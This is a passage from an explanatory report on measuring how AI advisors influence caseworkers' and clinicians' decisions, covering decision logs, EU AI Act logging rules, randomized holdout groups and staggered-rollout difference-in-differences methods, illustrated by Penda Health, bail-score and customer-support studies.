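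The order in which people read things can matter even when they make no explicit first judgment. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews had the most influence when they were negative and people saw them first. They had much less influence when people had already read the reviews. The log should therefore record whether the caseworker opened the application or the advice first.

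Asking for an initial judgment can change the final decision, so the grants office should ask for one on a random 10% of applications and follow its usual procedure for the rest. It can then compare the two groups' final approval rates to see whether asking made a difference. After a year, with 6,000 applications in one group and 54,000 in the other, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.65 percentage points.

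### Faults in the log

A decision log records when someone entered a decision, which may be long after they made it. Some Penda clinicians wrote up visits afterwards, so a patient might already have gone to collect medication when the tool commented on the prescription. Similarly, if a caseworker decides in the morning and fills in the forms at the end of the day, the log would show the advice arriving before the decision, although it came too late to influence it. If the advice came too late for a third of the advised applications, an average effect of −5 points would mean an effect of −7.5 points on the others. To catch this, the analyst can look for batches of decisions entered within a few minutes of each other. The system should also lock any initial judgment before it displays the advice.

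Fields can also disappear from a log. At Penda, the structured field for a patient's main complaint was missing from 10 April 2025, so Korom and colleagues had to drop the last nine days of the seven-week main study period from their analysis of how well clinicians took histories. A daily count of empty fields would reveal such a loss quickly.

The AI's influence is harder to notice when it fills in a field, because the log looks complete. Suppose that without the advisor, caseworkers label 20% of applications "weak budget" and approve 10% of those and 47.5% of the rest, which gives the usual 40% overall. The advisor then starts filling in the label and applies it to a third of applications. Caseworkers approve the same share of each group as before, so overall approvals fall to 35%. An analyst who compares only applications with the same label will find no influence, because the advisor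 changed only which applications get the label. The log should record who or what filled in each field, and the analyst should compare applications only on features the advisor could not have affected.

The log doesn't record advice from a separate chat window. A caseworker assigned to work without the advisor may paste the application into a personal chatbot, and one with the advisor may consult both. Suppose a caseworker starts at €18,000, the office's advisor suggests €12,000, a personal chatbot suggests €24,000, and the caseworker stays at €18,000. The office's advisor's weight, calculated from the log, is 0, although the two tools' influences may have cancelled out. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) examines this situation by giving participants advice from an enterprise AI, a personal AI or both. Its design also distinguishes trying to get the personal AI's advice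 from receiving it. An office could add a question to the form about whether the caseworker used another AI tool, although some people will not answer truthfully.

Staff who know that managers read the log may change how they use the advisor. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI recommendations when they knew that a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations accepted by workers whose use was hidden from the evaluator. In an office, staff might move some of that use to the separate chat window. Penda's coaching and individual scores instead encouraged staff to rely on the tool, so Penda measured the combined influence of the tool and the campaign. An office that wants to measure the advisor's ordinary influence should keep the log out of performance reviews and tell staff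 that it does.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that help public authorities decide whether individuals qualify for essential benefits. This would probably include an AI advisor on hardship payments, but not one on project grants for organizations.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let deployers, the organizations that use the system, monitor its operation. The article lists specific minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to activemind.legal's *Article 19*,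 providers, who develop the system or market it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods can be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change them. Employers who deploy such a system in the workplace must also tell workers before using it.

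None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left the text of the three articles unchanged but postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

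Logs that only meet these rules would not support the estimates. The AI system generates the logs, so they may have no entries for caseworkers working without the advisor, who are the control group. For an advisor like the one in the grants office, the three articles do not require a record of random assignment, the caseworker's final decision or the later outcome. Keeping logs for six months is also not enough, because by month 12 the office could have deleted the records from the first half of the year, which show who had the advisor then and how they decided.

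Technical standards are unlikely to close this gap. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logging from May 2026, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or provider can verify that it operated as intended. An advisor could pass that check on every application and still lower the approval rate by 5 points. Where harm is irreversible, the draft would require logs to be kept longer, until someone can identify the harm. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this draft nor the related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was final, so the draft could still change.

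The legal log can still supply part of the record, such as the advice and its version, if the office links each entry to its own decision log by application number. The office would need to keep both logs for at least the length of the study. Because the records contain personal data, the office should settle the legal basis and the retention period before it starts using the advisor.

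## Withholding the advisor from a random group

The grants office can run an experiment once its log records assignment, display and decision. In the simplest one, a computer randomly picks a holdout group of people, teams or cases to go without the advisor. The effect the office measures depends on whether it randomizes people, teams or cases.

| What the computer draws | In the grants office | What the comparison estimates after a year | Main weakness |
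|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 30,000 of 60,000 applications | The effect of advice on people who see it half the time | The same people decide both kinds of case |
| People | 60 of 120 caseworkers | The global effect | Colleagues influence each other, and people differ |
| Teams | 6 of 12 local offices | The global effect, including what colleagues pick up from each other | There are very few teams |

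### Randomizing cases

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the bail experiment in Dane County, which randomized cases. The advisor was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. Separate rules turned the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

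Odd and even numbers can be a poor substitute for a random draw, because anyone who knows the rule can predict the next assignment. In Dane County, a clerk numbered the cases as they came in and nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not time a charge to obtain or avoid a score. Caseworkers in the grants office can see application numbers, and one who dislikes the advisor could avoid it by taking odd-numbered applications from the queue. The computer should therefore draw at random only after an application has a caseworker.

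Among first arrests in the experiment's first 12 months, the judge demanded cash bail about equally often without the score (238 of 943 cases) and with it (243 of 948), because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 cases in which judges set release conditions from written files, without a hearing. Judges released people without cash bail in 18.3% of cases without the score and 23.6% with it, a rise of 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8 calculated from the published counts. The share of decisions that went against the recommendation fell from 57.7% to 51.7%. Judges were usually harsher than the recommendation, so following it more often meant releasing more people.

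The Utah trial randomized defendants, and anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Otherwise, a score shown at one arrest could affect a later decision about the same person, even though that decision counted as unadvised. The grants office should do the same for applicants who reapply, because a caseworker may remember the advisor's comments on last year's application. For the judges, however, the Utah trial still randomized cases, since each judge decided some with the score and some without it.

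Comparing each caseworker's own cases with one another gives a precise estimate, because strict and lenient caseworkers contribute to both groups and the differences between them largely cancel out. But the estimate may apply only to the people in the trial. Dane County had a single judge, and more cases from that judge would not have shown how other judges respond to the score.

### Why randomized cases misstate long-run influence

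A court that adopts the score will show it to judges in every case, but the judges in these trials saw it in about half. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who sees the score only sometimes might, to be consistent, ignore it altogether or apply what they have learned from it to cases without one. Either way, the trial is weak evidence of how the judge would behave with a score in every case.

Both published analyses of Dane County assume that a judge's decision does not depend on whether earlier cases came with a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests to make this assumption more credible. That rules out carry-over through repeat defendants, but the judge still saw more than 900 scores in a year. Imai and colleagues tested for carry-over between cases and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect it.

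The size of the error depends on how people adapt. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the algorithm more often as the share of their recent cases that came with advice grows. Call that share *p*. If the habituation effect is proportional to it and there is no skilling effect, then in the long run:

estimate from randomized cases = immediate effect + *p* × habituation effect

error = estimate − global effect = −(1 − *p*) × habituation effect

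In the grants office, with advice on half of the applications, the estimate tends to −2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −3.5 points, while the global effect is −5 points. Over a year of 60,000 applications, the office would expect to lose 2,100 approvals but would lose 3,000. Showing advice on 90% of applications would bring the estimate to −4.7 points, but would leave far fewer applications without advice for comparison.

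A skilling effect makes the error larger. In the earlier example, a caseworker who has used the advisor all year approves 39% of unadvised applications instead of 40%. With half the exposure, the rate might be 39.5%. The advised rate would then be 38 − 1.5 = 36.5%, and the difference would be only −3 points. The unadvised applications no longer represent an office without the advisor, because the advisor has already influenced the people who decide them.

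The same design can also overstate influence. Suppose the immediate effect were −5 points and caseworkers then came to trust the advisor less, producing a habituation effect of +3. The global effect would be −2 points, but the trial would again give −5 + 0.5 × 3 = −3.5. A result of −3.5 could therefore mean that the influence has grown to −5 or that it has faded to −2. Monthly estimates would help to distinguish these cases, because they would start near −2 if the influence had grown and near −5 if it had faded. An analyst could also extrapolate from the drift in these estimates, but only by assuming that habituation is proportional to exposure and that the immediate effect stays constant. Wang and Baiocchi conclude that this design has no straightforward way to estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without assumptions of this kind.

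Proportionality may well be wrong. Raji and Liu also describe a judge who follows the algorithm only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If caseworkers in the grants office became habituated only when more than 60% of applications came with advice, a trial with advice on half of the applications would show −2 points however long it ran, while full deployment would produce −5.

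Randomizing cases may still be the better choice in a small organization. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who become steadily more likely to agree with an algorithm, and compared randomizing cases with assigning people to different start and stop dates. If full exposure raised agreement by 20 points, assigning people gave the smaller overall error only with about 175 or more decision-makers. If it raised agreement by 5 points, the threshold was about 3,700. With fewer people, the noise from differences between them mattered more than the bias from randomizing cases. An office can also randomize cases if it wants to know how advice affects agreement now, rather than the effect of a year of advice.

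### Drawing and protecting a group of people

To estimate the global effect, some people have to go without the advisor from the start. If each of the 12 local offices has ten caseworkers, the grants office could proceed as follows:

1. Before installing the advisor, list all 120 caseworkers by their permanent codes.
2. Have a computer pick five people in each local office for the holdout group, so that differences between local offices affect both groups equally.
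3. Store the assignments in a table that the software checks at login and that managers cannot edit.
4. Draw for each new caseworker on the day they start, with the same odds.
5. Distribute applications by a rule that ignores who has the advisor.
6. Check the log every week for advice displayed to someone in the holdout group.

The fifth step matters because the draw makes the two groups of people similar but doesn't control which applications they receive. If a manager sent difficult applications to caseworkers with the advisor, reasoning that they have more help, that group's approval rate would be lower even if the advice had no influence.

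Some people will end up in the wrong condition anyway. The analyst should still compare the groups as the computer drew them, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose 12 of the 60 people in the holdout group persuade their managers to give them the advisor. These 12 are lenient and would approve 48% of applications without it. The other 48 approve 38%, so the whole group would have averaged 40% without the advisor. The advisor lowers the approval rate of everyone who uses it by 5 points.

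| Comparison | With advisor | Without advisor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By actual use | 36.3% | 38% | −1.7 points |
| Leaving out the 12 who switched | 35% | 38% | −3 points |
| By original assignment | 35% | 39% | −4 points |

Comparing people by actual use gives a badly wrong estimate because it moves lenient people from the holdout group to the advisor group. Leaving those people out also gives a wrong estimate, because the rest of the holdout group is stricter than the full group. Comparing by original assignment gives −4 points, which is too small only because a fifth of the holdout group had the advisor. Dividing by the difference in the share of people with access, −4 / (1 − 0.2), recovers the true effect of −5 points, provided that the advisor affects people who switch as much as everyone else.

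The standard error must also reflect the fact that the computer drew 120 people and not 60,000 applications. A formula that treats every application as a separate draw gives 0.4 points for a full year. In the earlier example, however, caseworkers' yearly approval rates had a standard deviation of 6 points without the advisor and 3 points with it. With 60 people in each group, the standard error is

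√(6² / 60 + 3² / 60) ≈ 0.9 points.

An estimate of −5 would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −6.7 to −3.3 points. The office would still detect the influence but would know its size only roughly. Adjusting for each caseworker's pre-advisor approval rate can narrow the interval, because much of the difference between strict and lenient caseworkers predates the advisor.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

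Penda Health has run two experiments of this kind with AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes in its Nairobi clinics. The first, with OpenAI, ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. Some clinicians left after being randomly assigned but before the experiment started, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it.

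In that study, 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main period, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. Adjusting for the clinic and for similarity among one clinician's visits barely changed those estimates, but it shrank the reduction in history-taking errors from 32% to 25%. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, so a second trial would be useful.

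Randomizing clinicians also made learning visible. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell to 35% among clinicians with the tool but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others, whose alerts were hidden. If Penda had randomized visits instead, the same clinicians would have written the notes in both groups. What they had learned would have improved their first drafts in both, so the comparison would have shown little or no difference.

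The second trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinicians in 16 clinics, assigning 52 of them to the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They did not randomize patients because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool and keep the two separate. The trial included 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

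Specialists who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated those with AI Consult better. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. If half of the plans were appropriate without it, about 63% would be appropriate with it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm.

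The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for clinic and clinician, even though the raw rate was slightly higher. The two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate is the fairer comparison, but its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a difference.

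These results are compatible. Only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of that rate. Many patients would also recover whatever the clinician wrote. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients, so a moderate benefit is still possible. An organization could therefore miss a large influence on decisions if it measured only outcomes. It would still need outcome data to know whether anyone was better off.

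Ratings of clinicians' notes are also an imperfect measure of their decisions, because a tool that comments on the notes can improve the writing more than the care. When Agweyu and colleagues counted specific decisions, they mostly found no detectable difference. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the patients with fever whose treatment was reviewed, compared with 79% in the control group, and newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5%. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed moderate changes. Decisions are easier to measure at the grants office, because each approval or refusal is itself a decision.

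The trial also shows how a holdout group can become contaminated in practice. A faulty setting briefly gave some control clinicians the tool, which led to 45 recorded violations before the team corrected it. The researchers excluded 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups, for example because of a shift change. These were only 2.9% of the patients who had agreed to take part, so excluding them probably did little harm. Excluding such cases is still risky, because a tool that slows people down could cause more handovers and so affect which cases remain. The grants office could instead count each application towards the caseworker who first received it, whoever finishes it.

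Earlier use of the advisor can also make the measured effect too small. The second trial began in the same network four days after the first ended, so many of its clinicians had probably used AI Consult before. If control clinicians had learned to write better notes from the tool, the control group would look better and the measured effect would shrink. In the grants office, if half of a new holdout group were former users, the group would approve 39.5% of applications instead of 40%. An office that repeats an experiment should keep the original holdout group or at least analyse former users separately.

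### Randomizing teams

Clinicians in both Penda experiments worked alongside colleagues from the other group. Agweyu and colleagues could restrict the software to the assigned clinicians' logins, but they could not stop clinicians from discussing patients across groups. They expected any influence from these discussions to make the measured difference too small. Caseworkers in the same office will likewise tell each other what the advisor tends to object to. Randomizing whole local offices keeps most of these conversations within one group.

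A shared budget creates the opposite error. Suppose each local office has money for 40% of its applications. The five caseworkers with the advisor approve 35%, which leaves enough money for their five colleagues to approve 45%. The difference between the two groups is −10 percentage points, although the office approves as many applications as before. Wang and Baiocchi warn about this kind of competition in hospitals, where an algorithm that sends one doctor's patients to intensive care leaves fewer beds for another's. They suggest randomizing whole sites, so that everyone at a site works under the same arrangement.

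If every local office has its own budget and the computer randomizes offices, the comparison would correctly show no change in the number of approvals, but it could still show a change in which applicants succeed. But with only six offices in each group, one new manager or one bad harvest in a farming district could move the result by several points. The grants office would do better to randomize people unless it has good reason to expect strong spillover or a binding shared budget.

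### Measuring accumulated change

A year-long holdout group shows the global effect in each month, but it does not separate the immediate effect of today's advice from the effect a year of advice has had on people. Google had the same problem with advertisements when Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether showing more or worse ads teaches people to ignore them. The learned change was small compared with the immediate effect on clicks, which shifted with the seasons and software updates. They found it basically impossible to separate the two by statistical modelling.

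They instead changed the experiment so that, after months of seeing different ads, both groups saw the same ads for a while. Their treatment in this "post-period" was identical, so any remaining difference between them must come from what they had experienced before.

The grants office could do this in month 12, after 11 months with a holdout group. If it switches the advisor off for everyone, former users approve 39% and the holdout group approves 40%, which gives a skilling effect of −1 point. If it switches the advisor on for everyone, long-time users approve 35% and first-time users approve 38%, which gives a habituation effect of −3 points. The office could run both tests at once by randomly dividing each group and giving the advisor to only one part. The tests should be short, because former users may return to their old habits and first-time users start to form new ones. Holdout members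 who receive the advisor can also no longer represent people who never had it.

A post-period measures the change only at the end, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a way to follow it as it happens. Google recognised users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Each day, Google picked a fresh set of cookies from a large pool that normally received the old ads, and served them the new ads for that day only. Comparing them with cookies that had received the new ads for months isolated the effect of past exposure. For ten changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level quickly at first and then more slowly. Google used such results to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

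The grants office is too small to copy the daily version. If each of the 60 people in the holdout group got the advisor for one day a month and handled about two applications that day, they would make about 120 advised decisions a month. The standard error of their approval rate would be about 4.4 points, which is larger than the 3-point habituation effect the office wants to track. Introducing the advisor to different groups on different dates is more practical at this scale.

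### How a long-running holdout decays

An organization can try to measure an advisor's cumulative influence by keeping a holdout group for years, but the comparison becomes less reliable over time. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn that the results of long experiments may owe more to problems such as unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias and trends that only appear to be real than to the true difference between the groups. All four problems have counterparts in an office.

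Survivorship bias arises when people leave for reasons connected with the advisor. Suppose that 12 of the 60 caseworkers with the advisor resign because they dislike being advised to refuse applicants. These 12 are more lenient than their colleagues and approve 39% of applications even with advice. The 48 who stay approve 34%, so the gap to the holdout group grows from −5 to −6 points although nobody has changed how they decide. The analyst should compare how many people leave each group and how lenient those people were before the experiment began. If the leavers differ between the groups, the analyst should report later estimates with a warning or as a range.

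Losing contact with even a small share of patients matters if the outcome is rare. In the second Penda trial, researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. That is under 1% of the patients, but the trial recorded only 196 treatment failures. If many of the missing patients were still ill and had gone elsewhere, counting them could have changed the comparison noticeably.

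Lost identity is mainly a problem for websites. People delete their cookies, come back looking like new users and may land in the other group. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* adds that when an experiment admits no new users, those who keep their cookies become less and less typical of users in general. An office can also lose track of people if it moves to a new login system or rehires someone under a new code. Suppose a fifth of the caseworkers get new codes after a year and the computer randomly assigns them to groups again. Half of them will switch, so a tenth of each group will have spent the first year in the other one. In the earlier example, the holdout group's rate falls to 39.9%, the advised group's rises to 35.3%, and the gap shrinks from −5 to −4.6 points.

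An apparent trend can come from any of these changes or from chance. If the gap widens, an analyst should check whether it also widens among the people who were present throughout. This check shows whether the trend comes from people changing or from the group's membership changing, but it does not remove survivorship bias.

The comparison also becomes less reliable as staff turn over. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and every new caseworker gets the advisor, the holdout group shrinks from 60 to 31 in three years. By then it contains only people with at least three years' experience, while the advised group includes many beginners, so a difference in experience can look like an effect of the advisor. The office can avoid this by randomly assigning new caseworkers to the two groups with the original odds, as long as it is willing to keep training some people to work without the advisor.

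Withholding the advisor from a random group of caseworkers does not stop it from changing the applications and rules that both groups work with. Applicants may learn what the advisor objects to and start attaching equipment quotes that they used to leave out. Managers may rewrite the guidelines around its recommendations. Comparing the groups misses this part of its influence. The comparison still measures how access to the advice affects a caseworker, but that effect becomes a smaller part of the total as the office adapts.

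When people leave the holdout group, the office can replace them only with people who have never used the advisor. Taking the advisor away from long-time users would distort the comparison because of the skilling effect. After a few years, most of the eligible replacements will be new recruits.

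## Introducing or removing the advisor in stages

Few organizations will keep a holdout group for years, but most install new software in stages, because trainers can visit only a few offices a week and managers want to fix early problems before they spread. In this staggered rollout, different groups start using the advisor on different dates. Until the last group starts, the groups still waiting show how decisions change over time without the advisor.

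### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose the grants office gives the advisor to offices 1 to 6 in March and to the other six later. Offices 1 to 6 have always been more generous, and applications are slightly weaker everywhere in March.

| | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices 1–6 (advisor from March) | 43% | 40% | −3 points |
| Offices 7–12 (no advisor yet) | 37% | 36% | −1 point |

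Comparing the two groups in March would suggest that the advisor raises approvals by 4 points. Comparing offices 1 to 6 with their own February rate gives −3 points, but 1 point of that comes from the weaker applications. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the waiting group from the change in the group with the advisor:

(40 − 43) − (36 − 37) = −2 points.

This removes any constant difference between the groups and any change that affects both equally. It gives the right answer only if approval rates in offices 1 to 6 would also have fallen by 1 point without the advisor. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, meaning that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the advisor.

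*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) calls the parallel trends assumption fundamentally untestable. In this case, nobody can observe what offices 1 to 6 would have done in March without the advisor. An analyst can still check whether the groups moved in parallel before March. Callaway and Sant'Anna did this for US states that raised their minimum wage between 2001 and 2007. They estimated that the increases reduced teenage employment, but the check gave evidence against parallel trends, so they advise treating the result with care. Passing the check is only mildly reassuring, because the groups could still diverge later. Monthly data are also noisy. In the example above, chance differences between applications alone give the estimate a standard error of about 2 points, so the office should use several months on each side.

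Parallel trends are less likely when start dates are chosen for convenience. Suppose managers give the advisor first to the offices where approvals have just jumped, because those offices seem to need it. Offices 1 to 6 usually approve 40% of applications but reached 43% in February by chance. Without the advisor, they would have fallen back to 39% in March, when applications were weaker. With it, they approve 37%, so the true effect is still −2 points. Difference-in-differences, however, gives (37 − 43) − (36 − 37) = −5 points.

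If a computer draws the order at random instead, an office with a temporary peak is as likely to start late as early. Parallel trends then hold on average, although 12 offices can still differ by chance. Since the organization is staging the rollout anyway, randomizing the order takes little extra effort. It should announce each start date late, because caseworkers who know the advisor arrives next week may put their difficult files aside until then. That would raise approvals just before the start and lower them just after.

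### How growing influence misleads the standard regression

When groups start at several dates, analysts have usually fitted a two-way fixed-effects regression:

approval rate of office *i* in month *t* = αᵢ + γₜ + β × advisorᵢₜ + error.

Here αᵢ is a constant for each office, γₜ is a constant for each month, and advisorᵢₜ is 1 if the office has the advisor in that month and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is meant to estimate the advisor's effect. It equals the difference-in-differences estimate when there are two groups and two months, but it can be badly wrong when offices start on different dates and the effect grows over time.

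To see why, suppose that six offices start in month 1 and six in month 12, and that nothing except the advisor changes approvals.

| | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early offices (advisor from month 1) | 40% | 38% | 35% |
| Late offices (advisor from month 12) | 40% | 40% | 38% |

Between months 0 and 1, the early offices fall by 2 points and the late ones do not change, which correctly gives −2. Between months 1 and 12, the late offices get the advisor and fall by 2 points. The early offices already have it, and they fall by 3 points as its influence grows from −2 to −5. An analyst who uses the early offices as the comparison group gets

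(38 − 40) − (35 − 38) = +1 point,

so the advisor appears to raise approvals when it lowers them in every office.

The regression includes this comparison automatically. CRAN's *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, the guide to a free statistics package, explains that groups whose treatment status stays the same serve as the comparison for groups whose status changes. The early offices have the advisor in both month 1 and month 12, so they serve as the comparison for the late offices. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that β is a weighted average of all the comparisons between two groups and two periods in the data. This example has two such comparisons with equal weights, so β = (−2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5. The three effects in the table, −2 and −5 in the early offices and −2 in the late ones, average −3.

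The same β can be written as a sum of those three effects:

β = 1 × (−2) − ½ × (−5) + ½ × (−2) = −0.5.

The regression gives the largest effect a negative weight. If the advisor's influence on the early offices had grown to −6 points, the estimate would have been exactly zero, and any further growth would have made it positive. An analyst would therefore find less cumulative influence the faster it accumulated. Using every month from 0 to 12 reduces the error but does not remove it. If the effect grows evenly, β is about −1.9, while the true average over all the months with the advisor is −3.4.

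Goodman-Bacon concludes that β has a causal interpretation only if trends are parallel and effects stay constant over time. Choosing the start dates at random makes the assumption of parallel trends credible, but not the assumption of constant effects.

### Comparing only with groups still waiting

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each cohort (the offices that start in the same month) in each later month, and averaging only at the end. The comparison group contains only offices that don't have the advisor yet. Suppose the grants office divides its 12 offices into three cohorts of four:

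| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort A, starts in month 1 | 40% | 37.6% | 34% |
| Cohort B, starts in month 7 | 40% | 41% | 35.6% |
| Cohort C, starts in month 13 | 40% | 41% | 39% |

The analyst can then proceed as follows:

1. For each cohort, take the change since its last month without the advisor. By month 12, cohort A has changed by 34 − 40 = −6 points and cohort B by 35.6 − 41 = −5.4 points.
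2. Subtract the change over the same months in the offices still waiting. Cohort C changed by −1 point from month 0 and by −2 points from month 6, so the effects are −5 points for A and −3.4 points for B.
3. Sort the effects by time since the start. The −5 belongs to the twelfth month of use and the −3.4 to the sixth. Cohort A's own sixth month gives (37.6 − 40) − (41 − 40) = −3.4 as well.
4. Average the cohorts at each length of use, weighting by their size. This gives −3.4 points for the sixth month and −5 points for the twelfth, although only cohort A contributes to the second figure.

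To measure cumulative influence, the analyst can instead multiply each month's effect by the number of that month's applications and add up the results. If the effect grows evenly with use, cohort A loses about 700 approvals during the year and cohort B about 270.

If the offices in a cohort differ from those still waiting, for example because most of them are rural, the method can give more weight to the waiting offices that resemble them. Parallel trends then have to hold only among similar offices. Callaway and Sant'Anna also widen the confidence intervals to account for the number of estimates. With 12 independent monthly estimates, there is a 46% chance that at least one ordinary 95% interval misses the true value, whereas the wider intervals contain all 12 true values with 95% probability. The survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment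 Effects* (2021) lists commands for these estimators in the statistics programs Stata and R.

However, no method can replace a missing comparison group. If cohort C had also started in month 7, no cohort would still be without the advisor in month 12, and the −5 could not be estimated without further assumptions. To measure the effect of a year's use, an office has to keep at least one group off the advisor for that year.

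Callaway and Sant'Anna also assume that a group that gets the advisor keeps it. If the office takes it away from some groups, their past use of it may still affect their decisions. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) develops estimators that allow for such lasting effects and for treatments that decrease as well as increase.

### An AI advisor for customer support

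*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used a staggered rollout to study 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company. The AI advisor, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies while agents chatted with small-business owners about technical problems. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

Most of the rollout took place in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two trainers ran the sessions, so people in the same team started on different dates. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October to 70% in January. Managers chose who went first, but they tried to send members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting service.

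Agents with the advisor resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. Much of that gap existed before the advisor arrived, when the agents who later got it were already resolving 2.0 an hour. After adjusting for differences between agents, months and lengths of service, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%, which is well under half of the raw gap of 0.8.

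The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed level. Such small growth would do little to distort the standard regression, and newer estimators, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, gave similar results. The managers' choice of start dates is a bigger worry. To reduce its influence, the researchers predicted each agent's start date from the date the first person in the agent's company, location and team got access. The estimated gain then rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour, while the estimates for chat speed barely changed. It seems safe to conclude that the advisor raised productivity, but the size of the gain is less certain.

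Agents came to rely on the advisor more while its effect on productivity stayed stable, so an organization that tracked only productivity would have missed the change. The third of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month accepted under 20% of them. By the fifth month, their acceptance rate had risen by more than half. The most skilled agents also accepted more suggestions over time, although the advisor slightly lowered the quality of their work.

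Effects on individuals also vary widely around the average. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. In an experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that using an AI assistant shortened response times by about 12% in the first of five skill groups and lengthened them by about 9% in the fifth. If managers let their best people start first, the early cohorts will be a poor guide to how the advisor affects everyone else.

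### What happened when the tool failed

The advisor in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from the usual 30–40% to nearly 100%. Because these outages removed the advice from people who were used to it, the outages give some information about the skilling effect.

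Agents worked faster during outages than they had before they used the advisor. Their chats were 15–25% shorter, and the gain grew with experience with the advisor. An agent who lost it after one month was not much faster than before, but one who lost it after three months was. The improvement came from agents who had followed many suggestions at the start, while those who had usually ignored them showed no gain, even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

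This evidence is weaker than the main result. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems at those times. Chats were only 10–15% shorter than before when the tool was working, so the figures would imply that agents were faster without the advice than with it. This more likely reflects noise or a different mix of chats. Chat length also measures only speed, and the researchers could not tell whether agents had solved the customer's problem in each of these chats.

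The grants office could record outages in its log, but they would rarely provide enough data to measure a lasting change. A one-day outage affects about 240 applications, so their approval rate has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than the −1 point skilling effect in the example. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 40 such days. A planned withdrawal of the advisor from some caseworkers would provide the data much sooner.

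### Job tests and the managers who overrode them

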